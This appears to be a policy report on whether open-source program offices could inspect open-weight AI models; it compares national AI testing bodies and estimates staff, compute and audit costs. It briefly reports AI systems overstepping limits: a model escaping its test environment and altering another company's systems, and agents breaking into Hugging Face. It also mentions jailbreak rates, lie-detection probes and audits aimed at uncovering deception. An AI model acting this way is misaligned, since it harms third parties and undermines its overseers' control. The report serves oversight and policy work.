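Later results suggest that CAISI evaluates Chinese models honestly. In 2025 it found that a US model was on average 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but in 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than the only US model it considered comparable. It also found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking fairly well, contrary to what the commerce secretary had said about Chinese AI. The cost figures are based on the prices developers charge for using their servers, so they are a poor guide to what a ministry would pay to run a model itself.

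The research group Epoch AI found a similar gap, estimating that GLM-5.3 performs at the level closed models had reached six to seven months before (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October 2026 and found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). Anthropic's researchers got around the model's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time with simple techniques (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). The same techniques did not defeat Anthropic's own closed model in its tests. Anthropic sells that model in competition with GLM-5.3, so its comparison needs more caution than Epoch's. But anyone can download GLM-5.3 and check Anthropic's results for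 it, because Z.ai released the weights.

### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. Like CAISI, it has no legal power to demand a model and relies on agreements with developers. Its main advantages are its budget and the salaries it can offer. The government gave its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, an initial £100 million in 2023. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and priority access to national supercomputers. That year it advertised senior research jobs at about £145,000, roughly half of which was an allowance on top of the normal civil service salary. An OSPO in a city IT department would struggle to get such an allowance for one person.

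The institute publishes methods, research and selected results, and releases its testing software, Inspect, as open source. CAISI used Inspect to evaluate GLM-5.2. Smaller offices could do the same, running the same tests without writing the software themselves, and OSPOs know how to maintain a shared tool.

In July 2026 UK AISI published its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at cyberattacks. The institute found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on narrow tasks as Opus 4.6, released in February. CAISI had made the same comparison. The two institutes work closely together, so the British analysis is only partly independent confirmation, but UK AISI has less reason to care whether American models stay ahead of Chinese ones.

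Their joint test of Kimi K3 took place before anyone could download the model. Moonshot opened K3 to users on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. The testers asked K3 to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the strongest US models averaged 28.5. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so real networks would be harder to attack.

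Testing a model before its weights are released helps because nobody can recall them afterwards. In this case, it also made the evaluation narrower. The institutes ran only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, and their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Waiting for the weights would have given them more freedom in testing but less time to warn anyone.

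### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is the only one of these bodies that can force a developer to cooperate. It is part of the European Commission, which set it up in 2024, and the AI Act gives it its powers over general-purpose models. It had more than 100 staff in 2025, but many worked on policy and research funding rather than testing. The Commission's fixed pay scales also make it harder for the office to match salaries at AI companies, or even at the British institute.

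Article 92 of the act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has requested from the developer aren't enough to show whether the developer is complying with the act. The office can also investigate a model with systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts who advise the office. In both cases it must first consult the board that represents the member states.

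The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. It can have experts from the panel or elsewhere carry out the evaluation, as long as they are qualified and independent of AI developers. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation reveals a serious systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, and can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market.

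The Commission doesn't appear to have announced an Article 92 evaluation of an open-weight model since its enforcement powers began in August 2026. Four months is a short time for a procedure that normally starts with requests for documents, and the grace period for older models has not ended.

Article 92 would give the housing ministry only limited help. If the ministry's model falls under the open source exemption, the AI Office could use the article to check whether the developer meets its few remaining duties, but not to investigate whether the model answers questions about benefits correctly. The office can download and test the model without Article 92, just as CAISI can test GLM-5.2 without a law. The article is most useful when a model poses systemic risks and the office needs the developer's records or access to unreleased parts of the system.

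In 2025 the Commission invited outside firms to bid for safety testing work worth up to about €9 million over three years, divided into six lots. Five cover particular risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, and the sixth covers tools for testing agents. The Commission's OSPO hires firms to run bug bounties in a similar way, with budgets of the same order of magnitude. Unlike the OSPO, the AI Office has its own technical staff who can judge the work, and a regulation that specifies how it should respond to a bad result.

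### France's institute and its pool of experts

France took a cheaper route in January 2025, when the government announced INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security, without creating a new legal entity or giving it powers over developers. INESIA coordinates four existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and the state data science group PEReN. Its staff and computers therefore mostly belong to its members, and a separate budget would be hard to identify. The general secretariat for defence and national security directs INESIA jointly with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise.

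PEReN may be the most interesting of them for this comparison. The French government created it by decree in 2020 as a small technical service for authorities that regulate online platforms but can't each afford a team of data scientists. When an authority needs to know how a recommendation algorithm behaves, for example, PEReN's specialists can investigate, while the authority keeps its legal powers and makes the decision. Like an OSPO, PEReN shares scarce specialists among many public bodies, but they examine other people's systems, while an OSPO's specialists mainly help agencies use software.

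One weakness of an arrangement like INESIA is that each member has its own priorities. If the testing laboratory needs its engineers for other work, the institute can't simply overrule it. But France could start evaluating models without waiting for a law or a recruitment campaign, and a smaller country with a good university and a security agency could do the same.

### The American review that left out open weights

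In August 2026 the Trump administration was running a new voluntary programme to review AI models for safety. Little about it was public. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wrote in Tech Policy Press that it apparently excluded open-weight models. He attributed this partly to a campaign by the chip maker Nvidia and a new association of small technology companies. They feared the government would restrict Chinese open models, on which many American start-ups depend.

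The case for the exclusion is that a review would have drawbacks and achieve little, since users can remove the safeguards reviewers examined. A ban on a model that failed would mainly stop law-abiding companies and researchers, because everyone else could download it from abroad. Open models also let small companies compete with large developers, and a slow review might prevent that.

MacCarthy agrees that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, but he wants them included in the review. He cites Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got out of its test environment through a configuration error and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting it from the tests that version 1.1 would face. He thinks a ban on a dangerous model would work better than critics expect, because most people get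 models from platforms like Hugging Face and run them on large cloud services, which US law can reach.

The Muse Spark example is persuasive because the weights are due to be published, which would make a fault in them harder to correct. The argument about bans is weaker, since a ban would probably keep a dangerous model away from most ordinary users, but a skilled attacker needs only one copy. The two sides also partly disagree about what a review is for. Removable safeguards are a good reason to doubt a review meant to stop criminals, but they matter much less if its purpose is to inform a public body about a model it is about to install.

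The programme's future is uncertain. In October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). It is to carry out an accord between the White House and six developers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence may let the industry set up its own organisation for safety and security standards. An adviser at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, recommended the security of open weights as one of the new force's priorities.

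### What became of the 2024 advice

Under an earlier administration, by contrast, NTIA's 2024 *Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights at that point but to keep the option of doing so later. NTIA called for the government to collect evidence about the models, compare it with preset thresholds, and act if a model crossed one. It also wanted criteria for which models should be tested before their weights became widely available, with public results where possible. It admitted that the government lacked the capacity to do most of this.

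NTIA also proposed tracking the "policymaking runway", which is how long open-weight models take to match a closed model's new ability. If a closed model gains the ability to build cyberattacks today and the runway is six months, the government has about six months to prepare before anyone can download a model that does the same.

In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden order that had led to this advice, and the government never adopted the advice as a complete programme. The part about evidence has survived, however. CAISI's estimates of how many months a model lags are essentially measurements of the runway, although they compare Chinese with American models rather than open with closed ones. The government has not adopted the thresholds. CAISI reports that GLM-5.2 will help build a cyberattack without refusing, but not whether that is serious enough for the government to act.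 Kimi K3 was tested before release, but the August programme apparently did not provide for such tests as a rule.

### Who lacks the means to test

Most governments have nothing like the British institute. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines what a body needs to evaluate models on its own terms. It distinguishes authority over design (who decides what to test and how to score it) from authority over infrastructure (who controls the computers, data, money and access to models). A body can have one without the other. For example, it might write excellent questions about housing benefit but depend on someone else to run them.

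Adan and colleagues examined three joint exercises by a ten-member international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran its own tests in two exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran some in the third. The researchers found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises. Kenya wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but according to the published reports, the lead institutes ran them. Canada's case suggests that national wealth doesn't fully explain which members ran models. The documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

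The AI Office also seems weaker than its legal powers suggest. Adan and colleagues cite it as their example of a body that runs tests designed by others. These exercises were voluntary and mostly took place before the office could enforce anything, so they don't show how it would conduct an Article 92 evaluation. But a regulator that uses other people's tests also accepts their decisions about what counts as harm.

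They also studied twelve African projects that evaluated AI. The African participants had a high degree of independence in only two of them, Sunbird AI in Uganda and a South African project on the language of social media posts. In both, they controlled the design and the infrastructure. Where they controlled only the design, they had partial independence at most. Adan and colleagues admit that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

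Some of the projects needed little money for computing. Sunbird's study of how much training data it needed used about 20 hours of processing on advanced chips, and a study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on one consumer graphics card. African hospitals supplied those scans, while researchers elsewhere designed and analysed the test. Lasting support was harder to get than computing. Every project relied on grants, free credits or other temporary resources, and none had secured the means to repeat its tests when new models came out.

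Open weights remove one form of dependence, because no developer can withdraw a model that the evaluator has already downloaded, but the others remain. An OSPO that downloaded the ministry's model but had no suitable servers, no testers and only a one-year grant would be in much the same position as several of the African projects. It could decide what mattered to German or Danish tenants, but it would need somebody else to test the model.

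Language is one reason for smaller countries to want their own evaluation capacity. In the third joint exercise, the AI systems that scored the answers were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part. Kenya did, but it had little control over the scoring. These results don't show how well automated scoring works in Latvian or Czech, but a town in Latvia shouldn't assume that a test designed in London or Washington is reliable in Latvian.

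### How these bodies compare with OSPOs

The testing bodies have stronger staff and methods than OSPOs, but only the AI Office has legal powers over developers. Most belong to ministries or institutions that also promote AI, which gives them conflicting interests. None is responsible for checking the chatbots that towns use.

| Body | Size and resources | Powers over developers | Independence | Openness of results |
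|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Small centre inside NIST, rented cloud servers | None, uses voluntary agreements | Separate from developers, but has to promote US industry | Detailed scores for several Chinese models, some secret test questions |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff in 2025, high pay, national supercomputers | None, uses voluntary agreements | Separate from developers, inside a ministry that promotes technology | Selected results, open source testing software |
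| EU AI Office | More than 100 staff in 2025, not all technical, plus contractors and a scientific panel | Can demand documents and access, impose fines and restrict models | Regulator, inside a Commission that also promotes European AI | No Article 92 evaluation of an open-weight model announced, it seems |
| INESIA and PEReN | Specialists from existing public bodies | None of their own, though PEReN assists regulators | Separate from developers, under joint direction of security and business officials | Contributions to joint international reports |
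| Typical European OSPO | One to four people if it gives advice, more if it runs software | None | Promotes open source and often works for the software's user | Publishes catalogues and guidance, but no model tests |

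## Which OSPO functions would carry over, and what would an inspection office need in addition?

The existing evaluators have specialists and servers, but it is not their job to find out which models the housing ministry and the tax office run. An OSPO could learn this through its ordinary work. The table lists the functions that OSPOs perform for software, and then what an inspection office would need that most OSPOs don't have.

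| Function | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Licence review | Carries over | The skill is reading legal terms, and a short list of licences covers many popular models |
| Shared catalogue | Carries over | Agencies benefit from knowing who runs which release, whether it is a program or a model |
| Purchasing templates | Carries over | A clause on test results works like a clause on source code |
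| Help for small agencies | Carries over | One adviser can answer the same question for many towns |
| Open tooling | Carries over | Software for testing models is ordinary software |
| Cross-border networks | Carries over | Agencies in different countries download the same weights |
| Component lists | Needs adapting | A list for a model should cover training data, which the developer may not disclose |
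| Bug bounties | Needs adapting | One wrong answer doesn't prove that a model has a serious fault |
| Disclosure of flaws | Needs adapting | The developer usually can't repair the copies that agencies already run |
| Independence | Missing | The office promotes the kind of product it would judge |
| Powers to obtain information | Missing | OSPOs work by persuasion |
| Computing capacity | Missing | The largest models need specialised servers |
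| Specialist pay | Missing | AI companies pay far more than public salary scales allow |
| Rules for hazardous findings | Missing | Licence checks rarely turn up anything dangerous to publish |

### The functions that carry over

Purchasing templates are probably the quickest to extend. Emendabili and colleagues report that Uruguay's digital agency is developing a master template with clauses on licensing, documentation, security and architecture. A lawyer could take a few days to add clauses on the exact model release and on access for an examiner. Every agency that used the template would then have those rights without negotiating for them.

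The Inter-American Development Bank's own OSPO supported 267 requests to reuse software between 2023 and 2025, or about 89 a year, and its network of government developers grew from 1,000 to 5,000 members. A small team can give advice on licences and installation for that many requests, but it couldn't test a model for each one. An office that took on inspection would have to keep the two kinds of work separate, or the advice would suffer.

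OSPOs also know how to maintain a shared tool and accept improvements from outsiders. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations go wrong, recommends that evaluators of open-weight models use fixed versions, repeatable attack procedures and community review. Software projects already handle their tests in much the same way. An OSPO could, for example, host the public part of a set of housing benefit questions and let benefit advisers in other towns suggest corrections.

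Small countries can rely on networks instead of building everything themselves. Trinidad and Tobago is designing its national OSPO with the development bank, the United Nations Development Programme and the University of the West Indies. A similar partnership could let a small country share a testing team.

### The functions that need adapting

The component list needs the least change. An OSPO could require agencies to fill in what they know and to write "undisclosed" where the developer has published nothing about its data, so that the next buyer doesn't mistake the missing information for an oversight.

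Bounties would need new rules about what counts as a flaw. A software flaw is either present in a given version or not, but every language model gives some wrong answers, so a researcher could collect a reward for each one. A bounty on the housing chatbot might instead pay for a type of question that the chatbot gets wrong at least 20 times out of 100, and only if the error could cost a citizen money. The office could run the 100 trials itself, whereas the organisers of the Commission's software bounties depended on the developers to judge the reports. Paying extra for a workaround, such as a corrected document or a filter, would also make sense.

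Coordinated disclosure depends on the developer being able to issue a fix while the flaw is still secret, which is often impossible for model weights. The inspection office should therefore warn the agencies that run the model at the same time as the developer, so the agencies can switch off the affected function that day. The drawback is that more people learn about the flaw early.

Delay in installing security fixes has also become more dangerous, at least for the ordinary software around a model, and an agency that takes a month gives attackers plenty of time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which the Chinese model GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

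### Powers, pay and staff numbers

A national law can easily require a ministry to register its chatbot, but it has less power over the model's developer. With rare exceptions, the largest and best open-weight models of 2026 came from China, according to RedMonk (2026). Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes a wide range of Chinese developers with different commercial strategies, so there is no single company to negotiate with. An inspection office would gain more from powers over agencies and their contractors, who hold the test results and logs, than from a right to question a developer in Beijing. It could leave questioning developers to the EU's AI Office.

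*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, mostly American, to determine who should audit advanced AI. Public bodies that examine products themselves need many people. The paper estimates that about 1,800 staff do this work in US aviation and about 1,200 for medical devices, but fewer than 30 for radio devices, where private firms judge the evidence and the government supervises the firms. More than 70% of the people on the medical regulator's auditing teams are technical specialists, a very different mix from an OSPO staffed by advisers and lawyers.

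Those specialists are expensive. In the 2024 salary data that Stein and colleagues collected, deep learning engineers earned $150,000 to $182,000 on average, compared with about $120,000 for cybersecurity specialists. These figures exclude the much larger pay packages at leading AI companies. An office that had to follow the ordinary municipal pay scale would probably hire people who could run other people's tests but not design new ones.

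### How much access, data and computing an audit needs

An office with a fixed budget also has to decide whether to spend it on deeper access, more test questions or better analysis. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far one can replace another. They used a small neural network, called a probe, as a stand-in for the auditor. For each task, they varied how much of the model the probe could see, how many queries it received and how many parameters it had. They trained and scored a probe 64 times for each combination. If two combinations score equally well, an auditor can trade one resource for another.

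The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes. With a reasonably large probe, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the gap can't exceed 1. Access to the model's inner layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because the gap depends entirely on the model's outputs.

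In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes replaced the model's answer to a query with its answer to a different query. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by how often it ranked a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. A probe given only the model's final predictions stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it had. The model's raw confidence score added 0.08 on average, the last inner layer 0.06 and the first inner layer 0.05. More data hardly helped beyond about 100 queries per model.

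The third task was to detect whether a reply from a real language model, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, was a lie. The transcripts contained an instruction telling the model to deceive the user. A probe trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to the model's inner layers scored 0.90 on average, slightly less than a probe trained on 100 transcripts with access to one inner layer (0.92). With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, the score was 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less.

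However, these lie detectors worked poorly on kinds of lie they weren't trained on. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on the trained kind to 0.67 on new kinds, and in one setting the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. An inspection office should be wary of anyone selling a general lie detector for chatbots.

For a downloaded model, the inspector already has access to every layer, so the remaining choice is mostly between asking more questions and improving the analysis. If the ministry wants to know whether its chatbot gives single parents worse answers than couples, the fairness results suggest asking more questions. Checking that nobody has swapped the model's answers is largely unnecessary when inspectors run the model themselves, but it could become necessary again if a contractor hosted the chatbot and passed on the results.

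The experiments aren't enough to estimate an office's whole budget. The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs, and none of the access levels that Goyal and colleagues compared included the weights or the training data. "Compute" in their paper means the size of the probe and excludes the cost of running the model under examination, which is likely to be the larger expense.

### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

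Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out a much more thorough kind of examination. They want independent auditors to check the safety and security claims of companies whose models are at most a year behind the state of the art. The auditors would look at the whole company, because it may have a well-behaved public product and a riskier model in internal use. The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs):

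| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could conclude | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a system, and some internal information | One system has no glaring problems, if the company's statements are true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some internals, test logs, safety documents, staff interviews | The company followed its own rules in the areas sampled | $1 million or more |
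| AAL-3 | Several years | All models and their internals, training data, major decisions as they happen | Significant concealment is unlikely | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Even well-resourced deception would probably come to light | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They don't consider the top two levels feasible yet, and they call their cost estimates very uncertain.

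The best open-weight models are probably capable enough to count as frontier AI, since CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US leaders. But Brundage and colleagues write about closed models and say that only part of their proposal is relevant to open-weight ones. The ministry also needs less than they propose, because it is only deciding whether to use one particular set of files, and the developer's other products don't affect that decision.

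Their rules on independence are more useful for designing a public office. Payment must not depend on the result, and lead auditors must not hold shares in the company they audit. Auditing firms should avoid relying on one client for much of their income, disclose their financial ties and keep auditing separate from consulting. People would have to wait before moving between auditing and the companies. Several of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI and would gain from a larger market for audits, but most of these rules would restrict their own industry.

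An OSPO would easily meet the rule about shares but would have more trouble with the rule about consulting, because advising agencies is its main job. If it helped the housing ministry choose a model, it shouldn't later sign an opinion on that model.

Funding is the weakest part of the proposal, as Brundage and colleagues more or less admit. An auditor hired by the developer will want to be hired again, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on other ways of paying for audits by the end of 2026, and at AAL-3 they would require the money to come from someone other than the audited company. A publicly funded office avoids this problem, though a minister who has just announced a new chatbot may be reluctant to fund an audit that could find faults in it.

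### Which demands fall away when weights are public

Much of the effort in auditing closed models goes into getting access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers get days instead of weeks before a release and often have to share one connection with a usage limit. The shortest test listed in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* is UK AISI's test of Claude Opus 4.6, which lasted three working days. The list was compiled from developers' and evaluators' reports with the help of an AI model.

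Investigations after an incident can be just as restricted. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved.

None of these restrictions apply to a model that the inspector has downloaded. Several arrangements that Brundage and colleagues want also become unnecessary. The weights are already public, so the office doesn't need a secure room to protect them. It can run secret test questions without the developer seeing them, and it can make its own version without safeguards instead of asking for one. It can also compare hashes to confirm that the ministry runs the model the office tested. It would still have to ask the developer about training data and unpublished tests.

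Among the research papers CSET reviewed, most of those that trained a model further or examined its internals needed the weights, while work on closed models consisted almost entirely of prompting.

But once a model's weights are public, the developer can't monitor its use, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes. Unlike with a closed service, nobody has a central record of how the model fails in practice, so the ministry's own logs become important evidence.

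### How many evaluators an office would need

Paskov and colleagues reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released in the 16 months to April 2026, or about 28 a year. If an office spent six person-weeks on each family and each evaluator worked 42 weeks a year, it would need four full-time evaluators (28 × 6 ÷ 42), not counting managers, lawyers or retests.

The six weeks are an assumption, but estimates from Stein and colleagues suggest they are reasonable for an inspection of this kind. They expect automated benchmarks to take one to three person-weeks and benchmarks with hand-made prompts to take two to five, for a total of three to eight. Expert red teaming for a serious risk would take much more, at 10 to 100 people for a month.

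The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides another check. According to miclchen's list, it describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for evaluating most systemic risks. The code doesn't specify a team size, so the table assumes three people.

| Depth of inspection | Person-weeks per family | Evaluators for 28 families |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks, lowest estimate | 3 | 2 |
| The initial assumption | 6 | 4 |
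| Benchmarks, highest estimate | 8 | about 5 |
| Three people for 20 working days | 12 | 8 |
| Six weeks of benchmarks, plus ten red teamers for four weeks | 46 | about 31 |

An inspection office should reserve its deepest inspection for some releases. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes the most intensive evaluation for releases that surpass the best closed models, standard tests for those that match them and lighter checks for those well below them. If four families a year received the 46-week inspection and the other 24 received six weeks each, the office would need about eight evaluators.

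This rule sorts models by how dangerous they might be, which may not match how much public services depend on them. A less capable model that answers questions in two hundred town halls may deserve more attention than a more capable one that no agency runs. An office with an OSPO's catalogue could use both criteria. If agencies used only ten of the 28 families, basic tests of those ten would need less than one and a half evaluators.

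Retesting could easily take more staff time than the first round. If agencies ran three modified versions of each family and each version took three person-weeks, the office would need six more evaluators. The finished chatbots also need testing, because their documents and instructions differ. Testing a hundred of them at one person-week each would occupy another 2.4 people.

An office with four evaluators would probably also want a manager, a lawyer, someone to run the servers and someone to deal with agencies and developers. That makes eight people, at least twice the size of a typical advisory OSPO. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction like the US would need hundreds of people, but their estimate includes in-depth tests for catastrophic risks and audits of the companies. Their estimates date from the first half of 2024, and automation may have reduced the work since then.

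### What the hardware would cost

A parameter stored at 8 bits takes one byte, so a model with a trillion parameters needs about one terabyte of memory for its weights alone, compared with two terabytes at 16 bits and half a terabyte at 4 bits. The largest model in Keenable's *Open-weight model scan* (2026), a rough web survey, has 1.6 trillion parameters and would need 1.6 terabytes at 8 bits.

A server with eight 141-gigabyte AI chips has about 1.13 terabytes of memory. It could hold the trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter, with a little space left for the text being processed. The 1.6-trillion-parameter model would need a second server. Many large models run faster by using only a fraction of their parameters for each word, but the server normally keeps every parameter in memory.

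Tampering tests can need far more memory, because the office has to train a copy of the model. A common method of training every weight uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 terabytes for the same model. Methods that train only a small set of added weights need much less, but a test limited to those methods would miss what a well-equipped attacker could do.

Simple tests are affordable to run. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one research project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. That is roughly $4,400 per model, or about $124,000 for 28 models. But a single run of one of these benchmarks on a leading model can cost $2,829.

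Tests of what a model can do at its best are harder to scale down. UK AISI says that some now need hundreds of millions of tokens. It also found that a fixed token limit can make a model look less capable than it is, because the model runs out of tokens on the longest tasks first. Testing the housing chatbot with 300 questions at 2,000 tokens each would take only 600,000 tokens. A small office could therefore test chatbots on its own and leave the search for dangerous abilities to an institute with more computing power.

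### Four possible designs

The simplest design is to enlarge an existing OSPO. It already knows the agencies and maintains a catalogue, and it could start within months by hiring four evaluators. Germany's ZenDiS also has engineers. But urgent requests for help, such as from a town whose chatbot has stopped working, would probably crowd out inspections, because nobody would call about a late report. After a few years, inspection might shrink to a checklist of licences and model cards, run by the same people who recommend the models.

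Alternatively, an evaluation institute could do the testing, with OSPOs as its channel to public buyers. The OSPOs would report which models agencies use, collect questions about benefits or taxes, and explain the results. Each would do work it can already do, and the institute would have no stake in which model the ministry picks. However, an institute founded to address cyberattacks and biological weapons will tend to give housing benefit low priority, especially when a powerful new model comes out. A written agreement that reserves and funds part of the institute's capacity for public services would make this less likely.

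The third design follows France's PEReN, the pooled team of data scientists that helps regulators. Its best feature is that the specialists can rely on the regulators' legal powers and need none of their own. They also have no open source adoption programme to defend. But such a team works on its clients' cases, which tend to concern companies that may have broken the law. The housing ministry isn't a regulator, so it wouldn't be a client, and a chatbot that is merely unreliable wouldn't fit the team's usual work. The government would have to make the OSPO, or the ministries themselves, clients as well.

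Finally, the government could accredit and supervise private auditors. Private firms can pay market salaries and take on more staff when many models appear at once. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* expects independent testers to support procurement decisions with repeatable methods and objective reports. Stein and colleagues would also leave simple benchmark tests to private firms under public oversight, but they want public bodies involved in tests that need deep access. One reason they give is that the information is sensitive, which matters less when the weights are public. They measured which arrangements go with which kinds of risk, but not which regimes work best.

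If private auditing fails, it will probably be because nobody wants to pay enough for it. A developer that gives its model away has little reason to buy an audit that benefits a foreign ministry, and a single town can't afford one. At the AAL-1 price, which partly covers things a ministry doesn't need, auditing 28 model families would cost $8.4 million to $16.8 million a year. If agencies always chose the cheapest firm, auditors would soon deliver very short reports. A central purchasing body could assign and pay the auditor itself, and a supervisor could repeat a sample of the tests. Brundage and colleagues want a supervisor that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

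These designs can be combined, especially the second and fourth. An institute could write the tests and check the work of private auditors, who would run the routine inspections, and an OSPO could tell both which models matter.

### Objections to giving OSPOs a part

An office that promotes open source could have a conflict of interest if it also inspected open-weight models. The development bank's OSPO reports more than 193,000 downloads of its tools and 20% annual growth in reuse as signs of success. If an office judged by such figures also inspected models, its negative reports would hurt its own results. Emendabili and colleagues also say that a key role of an OSPO is to correct misconceptions, including the belief that open source is less secure.

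An OSPO could compare two open-weight models fairly, because it has no particular reason to prefer either. Its conflict of interest is worst when none of the open models is good enough, or when a closed one does better. A separate budget and publication dates fixed in advance would help, but they wouldn't satisfy a closed-model company that had lost a contract. It is safer for the OSPO to suggest which models to inspect and for a different body to sign the opinion. Other public evaluators also have conflicts of interest, so they require caution too.

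A second objection is that OSPOs believe in publishing everything, and an inspection could produce instructions for causing harm. Most findings would be harmless, such as a list of wrong answers about rent limits. For the rest, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a fully open Swiss model, describes a more gradual approach. Before each release, its developers do a manual safety review that can stop the release. They give independent testers early access, including to versions with refusals removed, and provide the review report only on request.

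An inspection office could publish the scope and conclusion of every inspection but withhold prompts and methods that would let a reader cause serious harm. The agencies running the model and the competent security authority would get the full report. Withholding should be temporary and decided by someone outside the testing team, because the office could otherwise use secrecy to hide embarrassing findings.

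The third objection is that small states might all end up testing the same files. If each of the EU's 27 members spent six person-weeks on each of 28 model families, they would need 108 evaluators in total. If they shared the basic tests and each spent one week per family on its own language and laws, they would need 22, of whom 18 would do the national work. Some duplication is worth keeping, since a second team may find mistakes in the first team's tests. Having another country repeat one inspection in ten would be enough, and would take less than half of one evaluator's time.
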